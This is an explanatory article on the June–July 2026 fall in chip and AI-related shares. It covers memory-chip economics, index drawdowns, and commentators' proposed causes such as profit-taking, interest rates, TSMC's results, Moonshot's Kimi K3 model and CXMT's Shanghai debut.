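# The July 2026 sell-off in AI and chip stocks

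## What were AI stocks, and how far had they risen by mid-2026?

In July 2026, shares in chipmakers fell sharply, just after the industry's best quarter on record, and shares in other companies tied to artificial intelligence fell with them. Commentators disagreed over whether an AI bubble had burst. "AI stocks" is a loose term for shares whose price depends largely on the profits investors expect from AI. They include shares in chipmakers, cloud companies, data-centre firms and developers of AI models. These companies earn money in very different ways, and their share prices had also moved very differently by June 2026.

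### Prices, profits and indexes

A share is a slice of a company, and it gives its holder a claim on the profits the company will make for as long as it lasts. Profits far in the future count for less than profits next year, because investors want a return for waiting and for the risk. In the simplest textbook case, a company pays out all its profit and that profit grows at a steady rate for ever. Then

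price = next year's profit per share ÷ (return investors demand − growth rate of profit)

Suppose a company will earn $5 a share next year, and investors demand a 9% annual return and expect profit to grow 4% a year. The share is worth $100. If they lower their growth forecast to 3%, it is worth about $83, even though the company's current profit hasn't changed. A rise in the demanded return from 9% to 10%, perhaps because interest rates went up, has the same effect. A repricing is a change of this kind in expected profits or in the return investors demand.

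A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. The price-to-earnings ratio is the share price divided by a year's profit per share, often the profit that analysts forecast for the next twelve months. In the example it starts at 20. A high ratio usually means that buyers expect profits to grow, and a low one that they expect profits to shrink. The ratio can mislead in an industry whose profits swing sharply, because at the top of a boom the shares look cheap relative to profits that may not last. *SK Hynix seeks access to AI investors in $29 billion U.S. listing* (Lipschultz, Wittenstein and Shen, 2026) gives a ratio of 6.2 for SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip maker, in early July. Its American rival Micron had a ratio of just over 11 on 22 June, and neither figure by itself suggests a mania.

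A stock index tracks the combined price of many shares. The S&P 500 covers about 500 of the largest US companies. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, and the Nasdaq 100 covers the 100 largest non-financial companies there. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, or SOX, is the usual gauge for chip stocks. It measures the 30 largest US-listed semiconductor companies, according to Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index* (2026). It can include American depositary receipts (ADRs), which are US-traded securities that represent foreign shares held by a bank. The Kospi is the main South Korean index. It rose above 9,000 for the first time on 18 June 2026, in a rally led by the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, according to The Star's *South Korea's KOSPI index tops 9,000 as chipmakers hit records* (2026).

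A drawdown is the percentage fall from an earlier peak. A drawdown of 10% or more is usually called a correction, and one of 20% or more a bear market. These thresholds are conventions, and Charles Schwab's *Market Correction*, a brokerage's guide for customers, notes that there is no universally accepted definition of a correction. FINRA's *Key Terms for Tough Times*, a glossary from the body that oversees US brokers, reserves "bear market" for a broad index, though journalists often use it for single companies. Because a drawdown is measured from the peak, a share that climbs from $100 to $900 and then falls 30% to $630 is in a bear market, even though anyone who bought at $100 still has more than six times their money.

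FINRA's glossary ties "bubble" to prices that seem inexplicably high. A stricter definition, and a more useful one here, is a price rise well beyond what later profits can justify, followed by a large fall. Nobody can confirm such a bubble from a price chart, because the test depends on profits that companies have yet to earn, so anyone who declared in July 2026 that the bubble had burst was making a forecast about those profits.

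### From the AI user to the memory chip

People and businesses pay AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. The developers rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centres. Google and Meta also develop their own models. The hyperscalers fill their data centres with AI processors. Nvidia, the leading designer of these processors, has no chip factories of its own. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) makes its processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory that sits beside them.

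In 2026 much of the money at the lower end of this chain did not yet come from users, because the hyperscalers were building ahead of demand. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to spend as much as $190 billion that year on equipment and other investments (Choe, *Wall Street inches to more records thanks to booming AI stocks*, 2026). A memory maker's sales therefore depended less on what people were paying for AI than on what a few large companies expected people to pay later.

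This makes suppliers at the far end of the chain very sensitive to small changes in buyers' plans. For example, a hyperscaler that has 100 units of computing capacity and plans to have 150 by next year will buy 50. If it trims the target to 140, a cut of less than 7%, it will buy 40, and its orders to suppliers will fall by a fifth.

For memory makers the effect on profit is larger still, because prices change as well as quantities. A new chip factory takes years to build, so supply is nearly fixed in the short run. When buyers want more chips than exist, the price rises until some of them give up, and it can fall just as fast when they want slightly fewer. Costs hardly change as prices rise and fall. According to the accounts in SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share sale, the company took in 52.6 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026 and earned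 about 37.6 trillion before interest, tax and investment gains, so its costs were around 15 trillion. If its prices had been a third lower, with the same output and costs, that profit would have been about 20 trillion, a drop of nearly half.

Ordering habits add to the swings. Customers who fear a shortage order early and stockpile, and once their warehouses are full they can stop buying for a while. SK Hynix acknowledged that true demand might be lower than its order book suggested.

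The same arithmetic worked in the other direction in the first half of 2026. Chen (2026), in *Taiwan's memory sector in June delivers standout performance by a wide margin*, reports that June revenue was up about 54% from a year earlier at Taiwan's contract chip manufacturers, such as TSMC, about 24% at companies that package and test chips, and 288% at memory companies. Part of that gap reflects how bad the previous year had been for memory, as Chen points out, but memory companies have usually had very strong years after weak ones.

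### Why memory runs in cycles

Memory chips come in two main kinds. DRAM is a computer's working memory and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is used for storage because it keeps its contents without power. Both have traditionally been commodities, meaning that one maker's chip does much the same job as another's and buyers choose on price.

The cycle runs roughly as follows. Demand picks up and prices jump. Every maker earns a lot and orders new factories. These open together a few years later, sometimes just as demand is weakening, and the glut pushes prices down. Since a maker that stops investing falls behind its rivals, it can't cut costs by much, and it may go on producing at a loss. After a strong 2021 and early 2022, prices started to slide in the third quarter of 2022. Nick Einhorn of Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches share offerings, recalled in Morningstar's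 *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix's Record US IPO Tests the AI Trade's Hottest Corner* that SK Hynix had negative gross margins in 2023. In other words, its chips sold for less than they cost to make. The prospectus shows how quickly that turned round:

| Period | Revenue (trillion won) | Net profit (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32.8 | −9.1 |
| 2024 | 66.2 | 19.8 |
| 2025 | 97.1 | 42.9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 52.6 | 40.3 |

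The last profit figure somewhat overstates what the chip business earned, because it includes 17.1 trillion won of finance income. Before finance income, finance costs and tax, SK Hynix still earned about 37.6 trillion won in the quarter, more than its revenue for all of 2023.

The product behind the recovery was high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed it data, a bottleneck that engineers call the memory wall. To get past it, manufacturers stack several DRAM chips and connect them with vertical electrodes that run through microscopic holes in the silicon. The stack sits right next to the processor and passes it far more data at once. SK Hynix cites estimates by the research firm Gartner that HBM cost over five times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM in 2025. Every major AI processor contains HBM, Fortune (2026) reported, and SK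 Hynix is its largest maker, with 56.4% of the market by revenue in early 2026. The company was the exclusive HBM supplier for two generations of Nvidia processors, Hopper and Blackwell, according to *SK Hynix briefly tops Samsung as Korea's most valuable company* (Gordon, 2026).

HBM directly accounts for only part of the profits. Gartner put HBM revenue at $33 billion in 2025, out of $143 billion for all DRAM. HBM had a larger effect by making other memory scarce. It takes more silicon and factory space than ordinary DRAM, so when the makers switched production to it, they left too little memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Gartner forecast that in the second quarter of 2026 traditional DRAM would cost, on average, about three times as much as a year before, and NAND more than three times as much. Sandisk, which makes NAND storage, also gained from the shortage.

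SK Hynix told prospective shareholders that AI could soften the memory market's booms and busts, because business customers with long-term plans for AI and cloud computing should be steadier buyers than people buying phones. Those customers bought 43.1% of the world's memory in 2025, up from 26.5% in 2020. But this shift meant relying on a handful of giant buyers instead of many small ones, and the company listed a sudden cut in the hyperscalers' spending among its risks. Jing Jie Yu, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *SK Hynix stock surges in US IPO* (2026), expected the old cycle to return. Yu said the price increases "only exist because of such deep undersupply", and thought new factories due in 2027 and 2028 would end the shortage. Gartner also forecast a slowdown, with the memory market almost tripling to $633 billion in 2026 and then growing by only about 18% in 2027.

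### The rally to June 2026

Nvidia led the first years of the AI boom. Its market value was about $400 billion before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It passed $1 trillion in June 2023, $3 trillion a year later and $5 trillion in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It then more or less stopped rising, and on 18 June 2026, with chip shares at a record, Stockopedia's *US chip stocks rebound, SOX touches record high* still put it just above $5 trillion.

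By then the gains had moved to memory and the rest of the chip industry. The PHLX Semiconductor Index rose 87.8% in the second quarter of 2026, its largest quarterly gain in records going back to 1994, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). Intel's shares more than tripled in those three months. The table shows the records the main indexes set in June. All are closing levels except the chip index's, which is an intraday high.

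| Index | Record level | Gain in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,609.78 (2 June) | 9.6% by 30 June |
| Nasdaq Composite | 27,093.90 (2 June) | 12.8% by 30 June |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 14,461.79 (18 June) | 93% by 30 June |
| Kospi | 9,114.55 (22 June) | 115% by 18 June |

The two American records come from Choe, and the gains beside them from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. The chip index's high comes from FXEmpire. The fund manager Vanguard calculated the index's gain for the half-year; Axios reported that it more than doubled over the same months, but the difference matters little. The Kospi's level comes from Financial News' *SK hynix Overtakes Samsung Electronics to Become Top KOSPI Company* (2026), and its gain from Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Tops 9,000 for First Time*. The Korean index had first crossed 8,000 only on 26 May. Few of its members shared in the climb,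 and The Korea Times' *Chip giants push KOSPI past 9,000, masking broader market weakness* (2026) described a weakening market outside the two memory makers.

Individual companies rose much further. SK Hynix was worth $1.35 trillion on 22 June, and Gordon put its twelve-month gain at almost 900%. Micron's market value passed $1 trillion on 26 May, according to RTHK's *Nasdaq hits record high as Micron joins US$1tn club* (2026). Its shares rose 836.5% in the year to the end of June. In early July, Lipschultz and colleagues put Sandisk's twelve-month gain at 3,676%.

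The best-known AI companies shared little of this rise. Nvidia had gained 10% for the year by 17 July, compared with 209% for Micron and 506% for Sandisk, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026). Vanguard's figures show that the Magnificent Seven (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) together lost 1% in the first half of the year, while AI companies other than the hyperscalers returned 100%. Investors were rewarding the companies that received the data-centre money but, on the whole, not the ones that spent it. That is strange if the spending was going to pay off, because the suppliers' profits could last only as long as their customers saw a reason to keep buying.

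Still, rising profits supported the rise in memory shares. Micron earned $25.11 a share in the quarter that ended in May 2026, up from $1.91 a year earlier. Its profit had grown thirteenfold and its share price a little over ninefold, so the shares had become cheaper relative to earnings. The argument that they were overpriced therefore depended on how long such profits would last.

Axios also cited research that found booms tend to end in a crash when gains accelerate, volatility rises, companies sell a lot of new shares, and newer companies do better than older ones. The record quarter, the wild daily swings of chip shares in June and Alphabet's plan to raise $80 billion by selling stock fitted the first three signs. The winners did not fit the fourth, because Intel, Micron and the disk-drive maker Seagate have all been in business since the 1970s or earlier. Seagate's shares had risen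 by 449% in a year.

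## What happened to share prices in June and July 2026?

The PHLX Semiconductor Index fell about 10% on Friday 5 June 2026, its worst day of the summer. It then recovered and set new records, reaching its peak more than two weeks after the fall, before it began the long slide that most people mean by the July sell-off. The figures below compare closing prices unless described as intraday. The difference matters because chip shares often moved by several percent between lunch and the close.

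### Two sharp falls in June

The fall of 5 June left the Nasdaq Composite about 5% below the record it had set three days earlier. *Semiconductor stocks just had their worst week since 2020* (Amir, 2026) probably refers to that week. The Chinese newspaper report *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至7% 美光、英特尔均涨超10%* (每日经济新闻, 2026) mentions the fall but is mainly about the rebound on the following Monday.

Buyers came back quickly. On 18 June the chip index rose 6.4% to a record close, and Micron, Intel, Sandisk and TSMC also closed at records, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评：纳指大涨1.9%，英特尔、美光科技等多只芯片股创下历史新高*. After a long weekend, the index rose again and peaked at a close of 14,634.72 on Monday 22 June. The Nasdaq Composite was still 3.4% below its own record that day, and the two indexes peaked almost three weeks apart.

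The next day chip shares fell around the world. In Seoul, the Kospi lost nearly 10%. In New York, the PHLX index dropped 7.9% to 13,482.51, Micron lost 13% and the S&P 500 fell 1.4%, according to a Taiwanese market report, 三立新聞網's *晶片股慘遭血洗！美股收盤4大指數齊跌 費半重挫逾1100點、美光慘跌13%* (2026). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell less than 0.1%. Nvidia was down about 3% that afternoon, according to ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026).

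Investors pulled about $11 billion out of funds that track US chip stocks in the week to 24 June. Reuters' *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026) calls this the largest weekly outflow of the century. Investors had put about $12 billion into the same funds in the previous two weeks, so the withdrawals roughly offset those inflows. Prices also recovered, and by 30 June the chip index stood at about 14,270, which was 2.5% below its peak.

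### From the first of July to the low on the 29th

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* that the index fell 6.3% on Wednesday 1 July and 5.4% on Thursday 2 July. The combined loss was 11.4%, slightly less than the sum of the two falls because the second started from a lower level. This left the index nearly 14% below its June peak, which made it a correction. Micron lost more than 10% on the Wednesday alone, and Sandisk and the chip-equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research fell by about as much.

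Despite the fall in chip stocks, the Dow closed at a record of about 52,900 that same Thursday, and the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite both finished the week higher.

The chip index fell by nearly another 5% on 7 July, according to a Taiwanese report on the day's trading, *AI股拖累美股！費半重挫近5%、台積電ADR跌逾4% 道瓊創高後翻黑* (徐, 2026). It then regained some ground. Before trading opened on Monday 13 July, Reuters reported that the index was a little over 11% below its record and still up 83% for the year. SK Hynix had begun trading in New York on Friday 10 July.

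The week of 13 to 17 July was much worse, and the index lost roughly a tenth of its value. TSMC's shares fell 7% even though the results it reported on Thursday were well above forecasts, according to *费城半导体指数跌入熊市，日本股王一个月腰斩* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial daily 第一财经. On Friday the index fell another 1.6% to close at 11,673.89, which put it in a bear market. Based on closing levels, it was 20.2% below its record of 22 June, though 第一财经 gives the fall as 21%, citing Dow Jones Market Data.

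Chip stocks rebounded after the first bear-market headlines. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained more than 5% on Tuesday 21 July, and TSMC's US-traded shares rose 5.5%, according to 徐 (2026), in *AI股回神！半導體領軍反攻 美股費半飆逾5％、台積電ADR漲5.5％*. Chip stocks fell again the following week. On Monday 27 July, Apple overtook Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. The next day, Sandisk, Micron and Intel were among the companies whose shares fell between 8% and 24% during the day, according to 商傳媒 (2026), in *晶片股引發全球賣壓 那斯達克挫逾1%標普500逆漲*.

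The low came on Wednesday 29 July. The chip index lost 588 points, or a little over 5.3%, according to 三立新聞網's *美股4大指數全收黑！晶片股領跌 道瓊重挫1153點、費半跌逾5.3%*. That implies a close near 10,400, about 29% below the peak. Micron lost 9.5% and Nvidia 3.5%. The Nasdaq Composite was now in a correction, 10% below its June record, according to *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026).

Chip shares then jumped on Thursday 30 July. About an hour after trading opened, the index was up 9%, Micron 16.6%, Sandisk 24.1% and Lam Research 23.4%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块涨幅进一步扩大* (2026). A headline in the same newspaper gave the day's gain as 8%. The index was still around 23% below its peak, because recovering from a 29% fall takes a 41% rise. On Friday 31 July it opened another 5% higher but lost that gain within forty minutes. Micron went from 6% up to 4.2% down in that time, according to 每日经济新闻's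 *美股AI硬件个股快速走弱 费城半导体指数回吐5%涨幅而转跌* (2026).

### How much did shares fall?

The figures in the table below range from a modest dip to a bear market, though each fairly describes the same two months.

| Index, fund or share | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 22 June (record) | 29 July | about −29% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 22 June (record) | 17 July | −20.2% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 30 June | 17 July | −18.2% |
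| SMH, a fund of 25 chip stocks | a month earlier | 17 July | −9.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 2 June (record) | 29 July | −10% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 30 June | 31 July | −3.2% |
| S&P 500 | 2 June (record) | 17 July | −2.0% |
| Micron | 30 June | 17 July | −26.5% |
| Micron | end of 2025 | 17 July | +197% |

The SMH figure differs from the others. It comes from ABC News, which used afternoon prices on 17 July, the day other outlets reported a bear market in chips. Both reports were right, partly because ABC's figure covers only the previous month. The chip index made its last big jump, of 6.4%, on 18 June. Its level on 17 June can't have been much above 13,600, so over that month it fell by about 14% at most, not 20%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the fund's holdings. SMH gives a large weight to Nvidia, which was little affected by the sell-off before the last week of July. Nvidia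 was up 8% for the year on the afternoon of 23 June and 10% on the afternoon of 17 July.

TSMC fell more than Nvidia on the bad days, but usually less than the memory makers. Its US-traded shares lost nearly 7% on 1 July, according to 三立新聞網's *美股7月開局慘摔！費半重挫逾6% 台積電ADR狂瀉近7%* (2026), and more than 4% on 7 July.

Subhani reports that the Nasdaq Composite's 3.2% loss made this its worst July in 20 years. That is true but not very informative, because it compares the month only with other Julys. The monthly figure also leaves out the part of the decline that came before July, after the index peaked on 2 June, and the rebound at the end of the month. The index was down about 7% for the month at the close on 29 July, then rose about 4% in the last two days. It ended July about 6% below its record.

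Afternoon prices can be misleading. On 17 July, ABC News reported that Micron was up 3.5% in the afternoon and listed it among the companies the slump had spared, but the stock closed down 0.5%.

The averages also hide how concentrated the damage was. 鉅亨網's *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25% Sandisk、美光最慘* (2026), a Taiwanese article based on a screen by the financial news site MarketWatch, covers 523 stocks from the S&P 500, the Nasdaq 100 and the PHLX index. Between 30 June and 17 July, 19 of them lost more than 25%. These are some of them:

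| Company | What it sells | 30 June to 17 July | End of 2025 to 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | NAND storage | −40.4% | +471% |
| Corning | Glass and optical fibre | −39.5% | +77% |
| Marvell | Networking and custom AI chips | −36.7% | +122% |
| Intel | Processors | −31.9% | +158% |
| Applied Materials | Chip-making machines | −26.7% | +106% |
| CoreWeave | Rented AI computing | −26.5% | +2% |

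Most of the 19 companies make chips or chip-making equipment, or otherwise supply data centres. The list includes Generac, which makes electricity generators, and the data-centre firm Nebius. Neither Nvidia nor any hyperscaler is on it. The shares that fell most were largely those of companies that had gained most from data-centre construction. Seven of the 19 share prices were still more than double their level at the start of the year.

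Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts for the memory makers as the shares fell. Sandisk's expected profit had risen even faster than its share price since the end of 2025, so the shares cost 6.4 times expected profit on 17 July, down from 13.6. 鉅亨網 links such low ratios partly to the memory industry's cycle of booms and busts, and notes that Micron's revenue fell by 49% in its 2023 financial year.

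Chip shares fall by more than 20% fairly often. The PHLX index had six such drawdowns in the previous ten years, or about one every twenty months, while the S&P 500 had two, according to the Dow Jones figures in 第一财经. A 20% fall in chip shares is therefore weak evidence that a boom has ended, though the late July drawdown was much deeper, at 29%.

### What did not fall

In a broad sell-off, most kinds of shares fall together. In a rotation, investors sell one group and buy another, so the overall market moves much less than the group they are leaving. Every share sold has a buyer, so a rotation changes the prices at which people will hold each kind of share rather than literally moving money between sectors. The fall in chip stocks was a rotation if other shares rose or held steady at the same time.

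Shares outside the chip industry held up for most of the period. The S&P 500 lost only about 0.6% between 30 June and 17 July, while the chip index lost 18.2%. This was partly because Nvidia, which makes up a large share of the S&P 500, held steady, but other industries were also doing well. Financial shares in the S&P 500 closed at records on both 15 and 16 July, after banks reported good profits. The Dow Jones index of transport companies was up more than 30% for the year and close to its own record, and a fund of retailers' shares was near its highest level since early 2022. David Royal, an investment chief at the fund manager Thrivent, told Yicai (第一财经) that the spread of gains to more sectors was very healthy.

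On 28 July, the S&P 500 was up nearly 1% during the day even though chip stocks were falling heavily. Coca-Cola rose almost 6% after reporting higher sales, and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams gained 7%, according to 商傳媒. The Dow closed at about 52,900 that day, level with its record of 2 July. By then, the chip index had lost about a quarter of its value since 22 June.

Investors may also have moved into software, but the evidence is less clear. Constantin described a shift in the first days of July from AI chipmakers to companies that sell software to businesses. But much of the Dow's rise on 2 July came from Apple, which gained 5% after Bloomberg reported that the company had told suppliers to prepare 10 million foldable iPhones. Two weeks later, a headline from 鉅亨網 reported that IBM, a large seller of business software and services, had lost 26% in its worst week ever.

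On some days the selling did spread. The table shows how the main indexes closed on four of the bad days.

| Index | 23 June | 1 July | 17 July | 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −7.9% | −6.3% | −1.6% | −5.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.2% | −0.7% | −1.4% | −1.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.4% | −0.2% | −1.0% | −1.5% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.1% | 0.0% | −0.8% | −2.2% |

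The Dow hardly moved on 23 June and 1 July, but on 17 July ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell and only energy rose, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Media and consumer companies fell more than many chipmakers that day, with Netflix down 7.3% after a cautious revenue forecast. The week ending that day was the first since early June in which the Dow, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite all fell.

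29 July looks least like a rotation, because the Dow fell by more than the Nasdaq Composite. The day's biggest losers included Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres and fell 17%, but also two companies with much weaker links to AI. Lennox, which makes air conditioners, fell 21%, and Masco, which sells taps and paint, fell 11%. Alphabet rose 0.8% (第一财经, *美股收跌*, 2026), while the other six of the Magnificent Seven fell. So the June and July falls were mostly a rotation out of chips and other data-centre suppliers, but the day of the low was a broad sell-off. In the rebound the next morning, chips again diverged from the rest of the market, with the chip index up 9% when the Dow was up 0.7%.

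## Why did chip shares fall?

Commentators gave five main reasons for the fall: profit-taking after the record rally, the prospect of higher US interest rates, TSMC's results of 16 July, a cheap Chinese AI model called Kimi K3, and the stock-market debut of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. All five are plausible, but the last two came too late to explain the early losses. By the close on 16 July, the PHLX Semiconductor Index was already about 19% below its June peak. Kimi K3 came out the next day, and CXMT began trading eleven days later. Falling prices also forced some funds to sell, which pushed prices down further.

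### Profit-taking

Investors take profits when they sell after a rise to lock in their gains, and in June those gains were large. On the afternoon of 23 June, Micron and Sandisk were both down more than 10% for the day, but ABC News reported that Micron was still up 277% for the year and Sandisk 735%. Bret Kenwell, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, thought a fall was reasonable after such a rise.

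Some investors sell after a rise without changing their minds about AI. Suppose a pension fund wants to keep a tenth of its money in chip shares. If these rise by 87.8%, as the chip index did in the second quarter, and the fund's other investments stay flat, chips will make up about 17% of the total, and the fund will have to sell around 42% of its chip shares to get back to a tenth. Many funds make such adjustments around the end of a quarter. That would fit the 11.4% fall on the first two days of July, though this is only a guess based on the timing.

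Goldman Sachs' *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks* (2026) reported on 22 May that the bank's hedge-fund clients were already taking profits on chip and equipment makers, though Goldman did not think they had turned against AI companies. The chip index set its record a month later, so for weeks other investors were willing to pay rising prices for the shares these funds sold. Profit-taking alone therefore does not explain the fall, because it does not show why buyers would no longer pay as much.

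Steve Sosnick, a strategist at the trading firm Interactive Brokers, gave Reuters a possible reason: chip companies' earnings growth was more extreme than anything investors had seen before, and the question was "how long can we expect this to continue". The economist Torsten Slok raised a broader doubt, arguing that AI was paying off too slowly. Brokerage analysts were more confident about memory-chip companies. On 13 July, their price targets were more than 60% above the share price for Micron and more than 30% above it for Sandisk. Nvidia's target was also over 40% above its share price, but other big chip companies were trading close to their targets, which means that analysts saw little room for those shares to rise.

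The shares that had risen most generally fell most, which is consistent with profit-taking but also with fear of a glut of memory chips, since investors with that fear would have sold much the same shares. ABC News attributed the July slide mainly to profit-taking, but it relied on what analysts had said about the June slide.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates can lower the price of AI stocks by raising the return that investors demand from shares and by making it more expensive to borrow for data centres. The hyperscalers were relying more on debt, so higher borrowing costs could lead them to order fewer chips.

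In June the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, left its interest rate unchanged although inflation had reached a three-year high. Kevin Warsh, chairing his first meeting, stressed his commitment to dealing with inflation, and traders began to expect a rate rise. They bet on the Fed's decisions through futures, contracts whose value depends on the rate at a later date. The exchange operator CME uses the prices of these contracts to calculate the probability of a rise. For example, if the rate can only stay the same or rise by a quarter of a percentage point, and the contracts imply an average rise of an eighth of a point, the probability of a rise is 50%.

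The chip index fell by 13.4% between the close on 23 June and the close on 17 July. Over the same period, the odds of a Fed rate rise in September went from about 50% to about 52%, which is too small a change to account for the fall. In the textbook formula's example of a $100 share, investors demand a 9% return and expect profit to grow 4% a year. If a quarter-point rise by the Fed permanently raised the return they demand to 9.25%, the share would be worth about $95.20. Raising the odds of that by two percentage points should lower the price by about ten cents.

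The odds for the September meeting may be too strict a test, because investors could have come to expect a long series of rate rises without changing their view of September. But years of higher rates would have hurt most shares, and the Dow set a record on 2 July, the second day of the July slide. The prospect of more expensive borrowing doesn't match the pattern of losses very well either. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy AI processors, fell 26.5% between 30 June and 17 July. Micron fell by the same percentage, although its soaring profits put it in a good position to pay for its own factories.

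The odds had risen in the week before 23 June, so they fit that day's fall slightly better. Even so, the chip index reached its record close on 22 June, after Warsh's remarks. Interest rates may have made investors more willing to sell, but there is little sign that rates affected when they sold.

### TSMC's results

TSMC reported its second-quarter results on Thursday 16 July. Profit and revenue both beat forecasts, and the company raised its planned capital expenditure. Its shares were down more than 3% in New York on Friday afternoon.

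Investors may sell after good results if they worry about a company's spending plans. A chipmaker pays for new factories now and earns the money back over many years. If customers stop ordering, it is left with expensive, idle factories. An investor who already thought the AI industry was spending too much could therefore have seen TSMC's announcement as another large bet on future demand.

The announcement was also good news for other companies. TSMC knows its customers' plans well, so its decision to build more suggests they want more processors. Companies that sell equipment to chip factories should benefit first. Yet Applied Materials, one of the largest, fell 4.6% on Friday, more than TSMC. So investors were probably not reacting mainly to the details of TSMC's budget.

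A simpler explanation is that investors had already expected good results. Share prices respond to the difference between a company's results and what investors privately expected, and after a long rally those expectations can be well above analysts' published forecasts. In that case the results gave investors no new reason to sell, but no new reason to buy either. TSMC's report also came too late to explain the early July slide.

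### Kimi K3

On Friday 17 July, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released a model called Kimi K3. Moonshot said the model performed about as well as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot promised to make the model fully open by the end of the month, which would let other companies run it on their own computers.

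The worry for chipmakers was that Chinese developers design their models to need less computing, partly because the US limits chip exports to China. If customers can do the same work with fewer processors, hyperscalers may have ordered too many. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, gives the example of the delivery company DoorDash, which used Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for less demanding ones to save money.

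Taiwan's main index closed down more than 6% that Friday and Japan's fell 4%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). Some of the decline was probably a delayed response to Thursday's trading in New York, where Alphabet lost 4% after the Asian exchanges had closed.

In New York, the chip index fell 1.6% on Friday, one of its smaller daily losses in the sell-off. Micron lost only 0.5%, although it should have fallen further if investors expected AI to need much less hardware. InternetUA links Kimi K3 to the index's loss of about 10% over the week, but the index had lost some 8.5% before Friday's trading began. The index rose by more than 5% the following Tuesday, so if Kimi K3 had persuaded American investors that the world needed far fewer chips, that belief lasted no more than two trading days.

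US technology shares had also dropped sharply in January 2025, after another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, released a cheap and capable model. They recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies announced new investments worth billions of dollars.

Whether cheaper AI reduces demand for chips depends on how much more AI people use as a result. If a model halves the computing needed for each task, total demand falls only if the number of tasks less than doubles. *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3* (Lango, 2026), an article on a site for private investors, reports that Kimi K3 ran into a shortage of AI processors soon after its release. This is some evidence that use was growing quickly, though a shortage at one company could also reflect the export limits. Analysts quoted in TechNews 科技新報's *中國 AI 模型嚇壞華爾街* (2026) also thought investors had misunderstood the news, which they expected to help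 chipmakers. Investors in Shanghai seem to have agreed. On Monday 20 July, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp., a Chinese contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 5.4% on the expectation that more competition between developers would increase spending on infrastructure.

Kimi K3 is a large model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Stored at one byte each, these would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory before the model processed any input. A model this large can be cheap to use and still require many of the memory chips that SK Hynix and Micron sell.

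It hurt rival developers most directly. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, said that estimates of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined value had fallen by $314 billion. This could hurt chipmakers in another way. The developers rent enormous amounts of computing power, partly with investors' money, so they would have to rent less if competition made it harder to raise funds. That is a more serious concern than efficiency alone, but any drop in chip orders would take months to appear.

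### CXMT's debut

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM in Hefei, China. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July and closed 466% above the offer price, after rising as much as 535% during the day. That valued the company at more than 3.2 trillion yuan, or about $470 billion, according to Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026). CXMT expected the offering to raise over 66 billion yuan, which it planned to spend on new capacity, better technology and research.

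New capacity usually ends memory booms, and CXMT had the money and political support to add it. The company held 7.67% of the world DRAM market at the end of 2025. If it raised its output by half and nobody else changed theirs, world supply would grow by roughly 4%. In a shortage, even an increase that small can lower prices a lot.

Subhani considers the reaction to the debut a bit overdone because CXMT did not yet make HBM on a commercial scale and the global memory shortage was likely to last until at least 2030.

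CXMT was no threat in HBM, but much of the boom in profits came from ordinary DRAM, which CXMT makes. The shortage was forecast to last until 2030, but the analyst Jing Jie Yu expected new factories to end it sooner.

Investors learned little about future supply from CXMT's debut on 27 July. The company had already published its plans in its prospectus, and the surge in its shares did not add to the 66 billion yuan it raised, because a company receives only the offer price for the shares it sells. CXMT was also earning enough to expand without that money, and expected a profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the first half of 2026 alone. The debut did show that CXMT could raise far more in future, and that investors in Shanghai were paying more than five times the offer price for shares in a memory maker while investors elsewhere were selling such shares.

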